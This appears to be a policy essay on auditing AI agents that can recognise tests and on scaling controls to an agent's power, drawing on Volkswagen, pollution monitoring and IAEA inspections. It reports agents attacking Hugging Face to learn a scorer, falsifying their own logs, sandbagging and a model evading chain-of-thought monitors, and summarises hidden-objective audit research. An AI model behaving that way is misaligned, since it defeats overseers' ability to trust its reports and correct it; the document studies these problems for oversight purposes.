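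## Checking agents that can tell when they are being tested

A random sample of an agent's real work is hard to game, but owners also need to test an agent before giving it any real work. Tests help only if the agent behaves the same way afterwards. Suppose the bakery tries out its flour-buying agent for a week, reads every message it sends to mills, and finds no lies. The agent may be honest, or it may have worked out that someone was reading, and the bakery would see the same clean record in either case.

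### Conduct, controls and values

A check can examine an agent's conduct, its controls or its values. Conduct is what the agent has done, such as the prices it quoted to a mill. Controls are whatever would stop or expose a breach, such as a spending limit that the agent can't raise. Values are what the agent aims at, whether or not it has feelings about those aims. They matter because they affect what the agent will do in untested situations.

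The bakery's auditors examine its conduct by comparing its accounts with its invoices, and its controls by checking whether one employee can both approve and send a payment. They don't examine whether the directors want to be honest. Even the vetting of senior bank managers relies on conduct, such as past convictions and false statements. Courts also infer intent from what people wrote and did.

Nuclear inspectors likewise count material and check seals. They can report that a state's uranium is where it should be without claiming to know whether its government wants nuclear weapons.

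A rule requiring developers to prove that an AI agent has good values would therefore demand more than societies demand of corporations or states. One possible justification is that an agent's conduct in a test is weak evidence if the agent recognises the test. Another is that engineers can examine the inside of an AI model, which nobody can do with a company director's mind.

### Cars that passed in the laboratory

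Regulators have dealt before with products that recognise tests. New cars in the United States must meet limits on emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and asthma attacks. In the official test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds.

The International Council on Clean Transportation hired West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on ordinary roads. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable equipment to three cars and drove them on five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for NOx, and another 5 to 20 times. The third exceeded the limit only on a hilly route. Yet the two dirtiest cars passed the official test in a California laboratory. Both were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's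 *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

A gap between road and laboratory emissions doesn't prove cheating. The ICCT lists other possible causes, including equipment failure, poor maintenance and badly designed official tests. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars.

Regulators investigated further and demanded an explanation. In September 2015, sixteen months after the road test results appeared, Volkswagen admitted that its cars had software to defeat the test. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during official testing. The allegations covered about 482,000 cars, which emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution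 Tests* quotes the violation notice on the clues the software used to detect testing, such as the position of the steering wheel.

The road tests revealed how the cars behaved, but explaining that behavior required the software and Volkswagen's admission. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reports that a week later, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told manufacturers it would add tests designed to look for such software.

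*Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) uses the term "Volkswagen problem" for the difficulty of making AI safety evaluations deception-proof. The AI version could be harder to investigate. Someone at Volkswagen had to write the software that detected emissions tests and could be made to explain it, whereas an AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

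### Cleaner air on monitored days

Tests can also mislead when nobody has built a device to cheat them. The EPA lets many American sites measure soot and dust in the air only once every six days, because daily measurement costs about twice as much. The agency publishes the dates a year ahead.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days. The air around these sites contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Zou found no such gap at sites that measured pollution every day. The gap also disappeared when a site closed, even though the EPA's calendar still listed the same dates.

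The gap depended on how polluted a county had recently been. It was more than 7% when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual standard, and almost zero when the air had recently been clean. The measurements were therefore least reliable when a county was most likely to break the rules. Tests of an AI agent could have the same weakness if the agent behaves normally until a lot is at stake.

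Local governments probably played a part, since they face penalties if their county fails. On monitored days, cities were 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to cut pollution, for example by driving less. But Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so the warnings can't be the whole explanation.

More frequent checks seem to help. At sites that measured pollution every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance, though Zou found signs of gaming at some of these sites too.

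### What Iraq did not declare

Iraq kept its most important nuclear work out of inspections. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared and found it in order.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad that the IAEA had been inspecting for years. The earlier inspections had been accurate about the material Iraq had declared, but they could not show that Iraq had no weapons programme.

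In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can accept on top of their existing inspections. A state that accepts it must declare activities such as nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already inspecting there. They can also wipe surfaces and test the samples for traces of nuclear material, which are hard to clean away.

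These powers depend on the state's consent. Iran, for example, stopped applying the protocol in 2021. Even under the protocol, inspectors search for hidden activities and don't have to judge what a government wants.

An auditor who examines only the models an AI company offers for inspection is in much the same position as the inspectors in Iraq before 1991, who checked only the sites Iraq had declared. Like them, the auditor needs the right to look for what hasn't been declared.

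### AI models that recognise tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well AI models could distinguish tests from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test transcript the higher probability of being a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%. Newer models can probably do better. But a model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it.

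Auditors can try to make tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied Petri, an automated auditor that puts models through invented work sessions. They scored how hard it was to tell those sessions from real ones, where a score of 50% would presumably mean that the two looked equally real. The score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when they gave Petri instructions, tools and code from real work.

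Making the tests more realistic did not significantly change how often the models cheated on their tasks. This is mildly reassuring, because models that behaved well only when they recognised a test should have cheated more as the tests became harder to recognise. But even the more realistic tests were fairly easy to tell from real work, so the models may still have recognised them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

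An agent that knows it is in a test may attack the test instead of behaving well. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face during a test of their ability to exploit security flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

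OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents could already produce answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check whether they had reached them in the intended way, and they wanted to make their cheating look legitimate.

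Some of the agents tampered with the records of their own actions. The investigators found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though all the changes they saw were small. This weakens the case for relying on an agent's logs, unless its owner keeps them somewhere the agent can't reach.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it, and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they state that, except in cases they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their finding about motive depends heavily on the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, which the agents seem not to have tried to disguise.

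### When written reasoning reveals less

AI developers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. A monitor can read it for signs that a model plans to cheat. This is a little like an auditor hearing a board discuss a decision before making it, and it is useful only if the model's reasoning is candid.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the chain of thought has become weaker evidence. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI's description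 of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, meaning how well someone can spot misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from inside the company, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to evade them.

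Astra may well be an improvement, but if its reasoning reveals less, part of the fall in flags could come from the monitors missing more misbehaviour. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Searching for a planted aim

Researchers have tried searching models directly for hidden aims. To measure how well a search works, they plant an aim in a model, train the model to conceal it, and ask auditors to find it.

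Marks and colleagues (2025) did this with human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated systems that rate AI answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. But a human team can't repeat the same audit, because it knows the answer after the first attempt. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent to do the searching, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how it performed on the same model.

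Testing an auditing method on a single model can't show whether the method works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) produced 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An automated auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

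*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as switching languages, that might attract suspicion. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to work out which models were sandbagging, then another 80 hours in which it could also retrain them.

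| Search | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four human teams, one model | Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only question it | The three teams succeeded and the fourth failed |
| Automated auditor, same model | Chat, internals and training data | 13% success, or 42% when many runs pooled their findings |
| Automated auditor, 56 models | Chat only | 35.5% success |
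| Automated auditor, 56 models | Chat, plus a tool that tries many varied prompts | 58.0% success |
| Human team looking for sandbagging | Chat and internals | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Same team, second phase | Retraining as well | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

The studies disagree about how much seeing a model's internals helps. Anthropic found that tools for reading internals and searching the training data were key to solving its puzzle. Sheshadri and colleagues found that trying varied prompts worked better than any tool for reading internals. One tool meant to make the models more honest reduced the auditor's success rate to 22.3%.

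Part of the explanation may be that the auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and sometimes failed to use what its tools had found. A more capable auditor might gain more from the same access. The advantage of the three successful human teams is also hard to interpret, because they had the training data as well as the model's internals.

In the sandbagging game, the auditors did worse than chance in the first phase, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three harmless ones. Retraining was more useful. A single correct example of a task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance on it. But retraining also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof.

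Taylor and colleagues caution that they had only one team of auditors and ten models, including those from a practice game. They also trained the models to sandbag, and a model that began sandbagging without such training might be easier or harder to detect.

### What a clean audit proves

The value of a clean audit depends on how often the audit finds problems that exist. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden aim, and an audit finds 58% of these aims and never raises a false alarm. The audit catches 58 models and passes the other 942, of which 42 have a hidden aim. Passing the audit therefore lowers the chance that a model has a hidden aim from 10% to about 4.5%.

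More generally, if q is the share of models with a hidden aim and d is the chance that the audit finds it, the share of passing models that still have one is:

q(1 − d) ÷ (1 − qd)

With q at 10%, the success rates in these studies give:

| Chance that the audit finds a hidden aim | Chance that a model still has one after passing |
|---|---|
| 13% | 8.8% |
| 35.5% | 6.7% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

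The 95% in the last row illustrates what a much better audit would achieve, but no study supports that figure. Nobody knows the true value of q either.

Average success rates can also mislead. With chat alone, the auditor in *AuditBench* found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read summaries of Petri's sessions, it found the deference 41 times and the concern for animals only 37 times. An auditor should therefore use several methods and say which kinds of aim each one finds well.

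Real hidden aims may also differ from any that researchers have thought to plant. A clean audit is some evidence of good values, and would be stronger evidence if auditors published how often they find planted aims.

### Comparing the remedies

Unannounced checks would have prevented the gaming that Zou found, because it depended on a published calendar. They would have done little to stop Volkswagen, whose software detected tests by their conditions rather than their dates. AI models can also recognise a test from its contents, so a surprise test has to look like real work. Using a company's real instructions and code makes this easier, but Kissane and colleagues' results suggest that auditors are still far from making tests realistic enough.

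Measurement in real use avoids this difficulty because there is no artificial test to recognise. It works well for a fault that shows up all the time, as Volkswagen's did on the road. It is much weaker against an agent that would misbehave only after someone gave it control of a large bank account, since the money might be gone before anyone detected the misbehaviour.

Independent data, such as the mills' records, are probably the cheapest remedy for an ordinary business. But they show only what an agent did to the outside world, so they don't reveal a plan that it hasn't yet carried out.

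Access to an agent's internals offers the best chance of learning why it did something. Engineers can run the same model again with one clue changed, which nobody can do with a board of directors. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

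Companies may object that such access would expose their secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. A bigger problem is that the methods can raise false alarms. In the sandbagging game, tools for detecting signs of deception inside the models correctly picked out one sandbagger but also flagged harmless habits such as using double negatives.

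The Volkswagen case suggests starting with real use and independent data, since checking them takes fairly few resources and can reveal that something is wrong. Investigators can then examine the system's internals to find out why. But if an agent could do irreversible harm, waiting for something to go wrong would be reckless, so auditors should examine its internals before deployment.

### Whether to require proof of good values

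Some people may want developers of high-stakes agents to prove that the agents have good values. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports that demand, because controls are less reassuring when agents work together to get around them.

But regulators would need a test that agents with good values usually pass and others usually fail, and nobody has one. Automated auditors missed many planted aims, and human auditors accused harmless models. A compulsory test would also give developers a reason to train their models to pass it. Sheshadri and colleagues tried something similar when they trained models not to confess to their hidden behaviours. The models confessed much less often but kept the behaviours.

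Being able to inspect an agent's internals justifies going beyond the precedents in one way. A regulator could require developers of high-stakes agents to let auditors search the models' internals and training data for hidden aims, much as a state must permit inspections under the Additional Protocol. Developers would not have to prove that there was nothing to find. If the auditors found a harmful aim, the regulator could refuse approval until the developer had dealt with it.

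Otherwise, an agent's freedom should depend on its conduct and on controls that would work even if its values were bad. For example, the bakery's agent could have a spending limit, and a grid agent could need approval before it issues its most dangerous commands.

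## Scaling the requirement to power and track record

Most AI agents can do more harm than one that buys flour and less than one that runs a power grid, so someone has to decide how strict their controls should be. The institutions that check companies, banks and states demand more from those that could do more harm, and sometimes less from those with a good record.

### Small companies and large banks

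When the bakery was a single shop, it probably didn't need an audit. Since April 2025, a British private company has usually been exempt if it stays within two of three limits: £15 million in turnover, £7.5 million in assets, and 50 employees. Banks and insurers need an audit whatever their size, because even a small one holds other people's money.

The United States exempts smaller listed companies from part of the audit. Managers must assess the company's controls over its financial reporting, and at larger companies the auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Under rules from 2020, a company is exempt from the auditor's opinion if its public float (the value of the shares that outside investors hold) is below $75 million, or below $700 million if its revenue is below $100 million.

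The exemption may cost more than it saves. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but lost $719 million in earnings because they left weak controls uncorrected. These figures are uncertain because the researchers had to infer which companies had hidden weaknesses.

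Regulators place additional requirements on about thirty banks worldwide. These banks must hold extra capital, normally between 1% and 3.5% of their risk-adjusted assets, and help the authorities plan how to wind them down. Regulators choose them by scoring their size, links to other banks, complexity, business abroad, and how hard it would be to replace their services. State Street is on the list although many larger banks are not, partly because investors around the world rely on it to keep their shares and bonds safe. An AI agent that runs the payroll for a thousand hospitals could likewise deserve strict checks even if its developer is small.

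### Companies that stay below the threshold

A company just below a regulatory threshold has a reason to stay there. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, the economists Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu studied American rules that apply once a company's public float passes a certain level. They found more companies just below that level than would be expected without the rules.

They used the size of this cluster to estimate how much companies would give up to avoid the rules. For a typical listed company, the disclosure and governance rules together cost about 4% of its market value. This figure is the cost to the company, which may include managers' dislike of being watched, and it leaves out benefits to anyone else.

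An earlier study by Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009), *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that exempt companies with a reason to remain below the threshold invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and announced more bad news. Companies may use these methods to stay small.

Researchers at the European Central Bank found that large banks cut back some activities at the end of the year, when regulators measured them, and expanded again afterwards. This resembles Zou's finding that air was cleaner on monitored days. Banks can use such timing to avoid thresholds, but regulators can prevent this by using an average over the whole year.

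Companies can also ask legislators to move the threshold. In 2010 Congress ordered stricter supervision of American banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked senators in 2015 to raise the threshold, arguing that banks like his did not threaten the financial system. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had roughly $210 billion in assets at the start of 2023, the year it collapsed. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers, but also weaker rules and slow supervisors.

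An AI agent's owner can stay below a threshold even more easily by dividing the work among ten agents that are each too small to count. Under company law, a small British company that belongs to a large group usually can't claim the audit exemption, because eligibility depends on the size of the whole group. A regulator should similarly add together all the agents under one owner's control.

### How the IAEA reduces inspections

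The IAEA has one of the clearest systems for relaxing checks on the strength of a good record. For most countries it works like this:

1. The state declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors verify the declaration. A state with very little material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual procedures.
2. The state also accepts the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol.
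3. The agency compares the state's declarations with its own inspections and with outside information, such as satellite images. It looks for signs that the state has diverted declared material, misused a declared facility or hidden nuclear material or activities anywhere else. It must also resolve any inconsistencies it finds.
4. If the agency completes this evaluation and finds no such signs, it concludes that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. This is called the broader conclusion. A state that hasn't accepted the Additional Protocol can only get a narrower conclusion about the material it declared.
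5. The agency then plans lighter inspections for the state, known as integrated safeguards.
6. The agency repeats the evaluation every year.

Getting from step 2 to step 4 usually takes four to ten years, but the reward can be substantial. Laura Rockwood, a former senior lawyer at the agency, gives an example in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. If the agency is confident that a state has no secret plant for reprocessing used fuel, it can inspect some power reactors once a year instead of four times, because the state couldn't extract plutonium for a bomb from the fuel without such a plant.

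The lighter inspections don't begin automatically. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) reports that 74 states had the broader conclusion for that year, and that 70 of them had integrated safeguards for at least part of it. The IAEA reports that the number with the conclusion rose to 75 in 2024, when Morocco received it for the first time. It was also 75 for 2025, with another 63 states still under evaluation, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The United Arab Emirates has now received the conclusion four years in a row, according to Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*

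The agency could not draw the conclusion for Ukraine in 2025, because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. Withholding it was sensible, because the agency needs evidence to justify lighter inspections. An owner who loses an AI agent's logs in a fire should go back to stricter checks for the same reason. In practice, however, diplomats in Vienna have said that the agency is unlikely to take the conclusion away from a state that has it.

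Giving inspectors this much discretion is controversial. In 2012 Russia and some other states objected that the agency might judge countries on political or subjective grounds. Rockwood thinks many of the objections were disingenuous, but an owner whose AI agent faces stricter checks than a competitor's would have a similar complaint. Publishing the criteria and giving reasons for each decision would partly answer that complaint.

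### When the smallest states were the problem

The small quantities protocol follows the same reasoning as the audit exemption for small companies. It assumes that a state with almost no nuclear material needs little checking. But the 1974 version suspended even the state's duty to give the agency an initial list of its material, along with the agency's right to verify in the country. Inspectors therefore had no good way to confirm that a state had as little material as it claimed.

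Experience did not support the assumption that small nuclear programmes were safe. Herman Nackaerts, then head of safeguards at the IAEA, said the biggest problems had arisen in states with limited facilities and involved material that was undeclared or previously exempt (Carnegie Endowment, 2011).

In 2005 the agency's board decided that the old protocol was a weakness. The new version restores the initial list and some inspections, and it isn't available to a state that has a nuclear facility or plans to build one. Each existing protocol changed only if the state agreed, and 15 states still had the old version at the end of 2024. The agency now refuses to draw any conclusion about those states, which gives them a reason to update.

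Owners of exempt AI agents should therefore still have to say which agents they run and what those agents can access. If an owner plans to give an exempt agent greater powers, the exemption should end before the agent receives them.

### Why a good record says little about the future

The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* makes clear that the broader conclusion covers what the agency found in one year, so it is not a prediction of what a state will do. A state can also keep a good record by hiding its activities, as Iraq did before 1991. The agency found that Iran, which did not have the broader conclusion, had deceived it for twenty years about the scope of its nuclear activities (Carnegie Endowment, 2015).

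Intentions can also change without any earlier deceit. Japan has received the broader conclusion every year since 2004, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*. It stores several tonnes of separated plutonium, and the agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. There is no sign that Japan wants a bomb, but we can't predict from its record what a government elected in 2040 will want. A good record also doesn't reduce the amount of plutonium, which is why inspections continue.

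An AI agent may also behave well as a way to gain power. A seller on an online marketplace might deliver 500 cheap phone cases, earn an excellent rating, and then take payment for 50 laptops that don't exist. The rating would be accurate, but buyers would be wrong to infer from it how he would behave when he could gain more by cheating. Five hundred honest £20 payments by the bakery's agent are likewise weak evidence about what it would do with £1 million. A record should justify only modest increases in freedom, so that the agent has to build up evidence at each new level.

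### Thresholds for AI developers

AI laws use some of the same methods to decide which developers to check most closely:

| Law | Main threshold |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Trains the largest models and has yearly revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations; the heaviest duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million |
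| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Has trained a model with more than 10^25 calculations, though the European Commission can add or remove models |

A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small businesses, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a company's models are. Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised about $2 billion in 2025 without selling a product. A company like this could build a very powerful model while earning no revenue.

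The computing power used in training is closer to what matters, and developers can estimate it before training starts. But methods improve, so a given amount of computing power produces a better model each year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train the weaker GPT-4.5. A developer could also stay below the limit by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or by using more computing power for each answer once the model is in use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, 2024) recommends using training computing power as a first filter for models that need a closer look. This seems right to me, though the limits will need regular revision.

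A third option is to set thresholds by capability, such as whether a model can break into well-defended computers. Capability thresholds best match the harm regulators fear, but regulators can only apply them after testing the model, and models can hide their abilities. It makes sense to use computing power to decide which models need testing, and test results to decide what safeguards they need. The European Commission's power to add models below the computing-power limit helps protect against developers who plan their training to stay under it.

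### Levels of autonomy

These thresholds apply to developers and models, but the same model can power an agent that asks permission for everything and one that asks for nothing. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five levels according to what is left for the user to do:

| Level | The user's role | Example at the bakery |
|---|---|---|
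| 1 | Operator | A manager chooses a mill and asks the agent to draft the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | The manager and the agent divide the work and can take over from each other |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans the orders and asks the manager about preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything, but asks before large or unusual orders |
| 5 | Observer | The manager can only watch, or stop the agent in an emergency |

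They propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. An independent body would issue a certificate after examining the agent's abilities and the setting in which it works. The developer could still offer the agent at a lower level. A certificate would help the bakery, which can't test an agent thoroughly itself, and the mills, which could ask to see it before letting the agent place orders.

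The levels describe how much supervision an agent has, not how much harm it could do. A level 5 agent that chooses the music in the bakery's shop is harmless. Supervision can also exist in name only. A manager who approves 500 orders a day without reading them is really an observer, so whoever issues the certificates should check how people use the agent in practice.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its AI model, Claude, to think and behave. In it, the company says it expects to let AI systems do more autonomously as trust in their values and behaviour improves. It regards giving them high-stakes power that nobody can take back as a much bigger step.

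The constitution's approach is similar to the IAEA's, and its distinction about irrevocable power is a good one. But the IAEA doesn't build reactors, while Anthropic makes Claude, earns money from it and decides how far to trust it. The constitution also doesn't set a measurable standard for when trust has improved enough. For agents that could do serious harm, an outside body should make that judgement or at least check it.

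### Whether a record survives a change

The Boeing 737 had been flying for about fifty years when Boeing introduced the 737 MAX, which American regulators approved as a new version of the existing aircraft. But the MAX had new software that could push the nose down automatically, based on readings from a single sensor. The safety record of earlier 737s provided no evidence about this software. When the sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

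An AI agent can change this much in an afternoon. Suppose the bakery's agent has made 30,000 payments without a mistake. Its error rate is probably below 0.01% (3 divided by 30,000). If the developer then replaces the underlying model and the new version makes 300 payments correctly, the bakery can conclude only that the new error rate is probably below 1%. The bakery could recover some of the lost evidence by giving the new model the 30,000 old invoices and comparing its decisions with the old model's. This would not test how the new model negotiates with mills, because the mills' saved messages don't change in response to what it says.

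Not every change destroys the whole record:

| What changes | What the record still supports | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying model | Controls outside the agent, such as the bank's spending limit | The agent's conduct, and any search for hidden aims |
| The number of copies | How one copy behaves on similar work | The total harm all the copies could do, and how they act together |
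| The tools | Conduct with the old tools | What the new tool makes possible, alone and combined with the others |

An agent that copies itself shouldn't get a new permission for each copy. Blycha and colleagues define an AI agent broadly enough to include copies it makes of itself, other agents it creates, and several agents acting together. A licence needs a definition like this, or an agent could escape the licence's limits by making another agent.

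Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true. They would have auditors periodically review slow-moving matters such as a company's safety culture, examine major changes such as new models when they happen, and continuously monitor fast-changing software. Repeating the full audit after every update would be less practical and could encourage owners to delay security fixes.

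To get earlier warning, the IAEA also asks states to provide a new facility's design when they decide to build it, rather than shortly before nuclear material arrives. A similar rule could require the owner of a high-stakes agent to report a new tool before connecting it.

### An illustration with three agents

Three imaginary agents have different amounts of power. A booking assistant arranges trips for one person and can spend up to £2,000. A trading agent runs a small firm with £5 million of capital. A training agent edits the code that an AI developer uses to train the agent's successors. That role gives it more power than most of the research work that OpenAI's agents already do.

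The scores below are only an illustration. They run from 1, for little concern, to 3, for serious concern.

| | Booking assistant | Trading agent | Training agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss | 1: £2,000 and a ruined holiday | 2: £5 million, plus losses to other traders | 3: No clear upper limit |
| Reversibility | 1: The user can cancel most bookings | 3: The money is usually gone | 2: The developer can delete a faulty successor, but only until it spreads |
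| Detectability | 1: The user sees every booking | 2: Losses are obvious, but market manipulation may not be | 3: A harmful change could be a few lines among thousands |
| Assets | 1: The owner can cover the loss | 2: The firm can cover some of the losses to others | 2: A large developer can pay for most harms, but not the worst |

The scores shouldn't be added up, because the totals of 4, 9 and 10 make the trading agent look almost as dangerous as the training agent. A large sum of money can't compensate for a catastrophe, and being easy to notice doesn't make one less serious.

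Each score should inform a different decision. The worst loss and the owner's assets together show whether liability can work or whether the agent needs prior approval. Reversibility shows whether someone has to approve individual actions. Detectability shows how much to spend on auditors and independent data.

| | Booking assistant | Trading agent | Training agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | An ordinary account with a £2,000 limit | A registered company that may only trade listed shares, with limits enforced by its broker | A licence that lists which code the agent may edit, and excludes its own tests, logs and monitors |
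| Duties | The user sets the limit, and the deployer pays for faults | A named person can stop the agent, and the firm keeps enough capital | A named executive is responsible, and people approve every change that affects training |
| Disclosure | Tells websites that it is an AI | Gives the regulator its trading records and reports incidents within a day | The developer reports regularly on internal use, and immediately if the agent evades a control |
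| Audit | The user reads the card statement | A yearly independent audit, with random checks in between | Outside auditors, whom the developer doesn't choose, search for hidden aims before each successor is trained |
| Review date | When the limit or tools change | Every year, and before a new model or strategy | Every three months, and before work on each successor |

The trading firm could sit under a human-controlled holding company, as Brensing suggests, with its purpose fixed in advance. The broker's limits are essential because trading software can do damage before anyone reacts. In 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed new software incorrectly and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

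The firm's capital also limits how much penalties can deter. If the authorities would detect market manipulation 20% of the time, and the firm could pay at most £5 million, the expected penalty is at most £1 million, which deters only schemes that would gain less than that. To prevent larger schemes, the regulator has to improve detection, demand more capital or limit the size of the agent's trades.

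A good record should loosen these requirements more for some agents than for others. After a year of correct bookings, the user might reasonably raise the assistant's limit to £3,000. The trading agent's maximum trade size could increase in small steps. The training agent could get faster approval for routine changes, but never permission to edit its own monitors, because one bad change to them could hide all the others.

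### How requirements weaken over time

Even well-designed requirements may not last. New York's RAISE Act became weaker between the legislature's vote in June 2025 and the governor's final agreement with its sponsors. The original bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, so it could have applied to a rich company with no revenue. It also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The agreed version dropped the ban and adopted a revenue threshold for its heaviest duties. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

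Technology companies had lobbied against the bill. In November 2025 a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors. The changes also brought New York closer to California's law, which is another possible explanation for them besides lobbying, since similar rules are cheaper to follow.

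Jurisdictions also weaken rules to keep or attract business. After a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package in 2024, Tesla moved its legal home to Texas, and other companies considered leaving. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to sue over deals that benefit a controlling shareholder. Two months later, Texas let its listed companies block certain lawsuits by shareholders who own less than 3% of the shares. Both laws weaken a check on directors, though supporters said they would discourage wasteful lawsuits.

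Europe has made similar choices to help its companies compete. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to limit sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The earlier rules would have covered many companies with 250 employees. The EU has also delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. Even so, the delay gives companies more than another year to deploy agents without meeting those rules.

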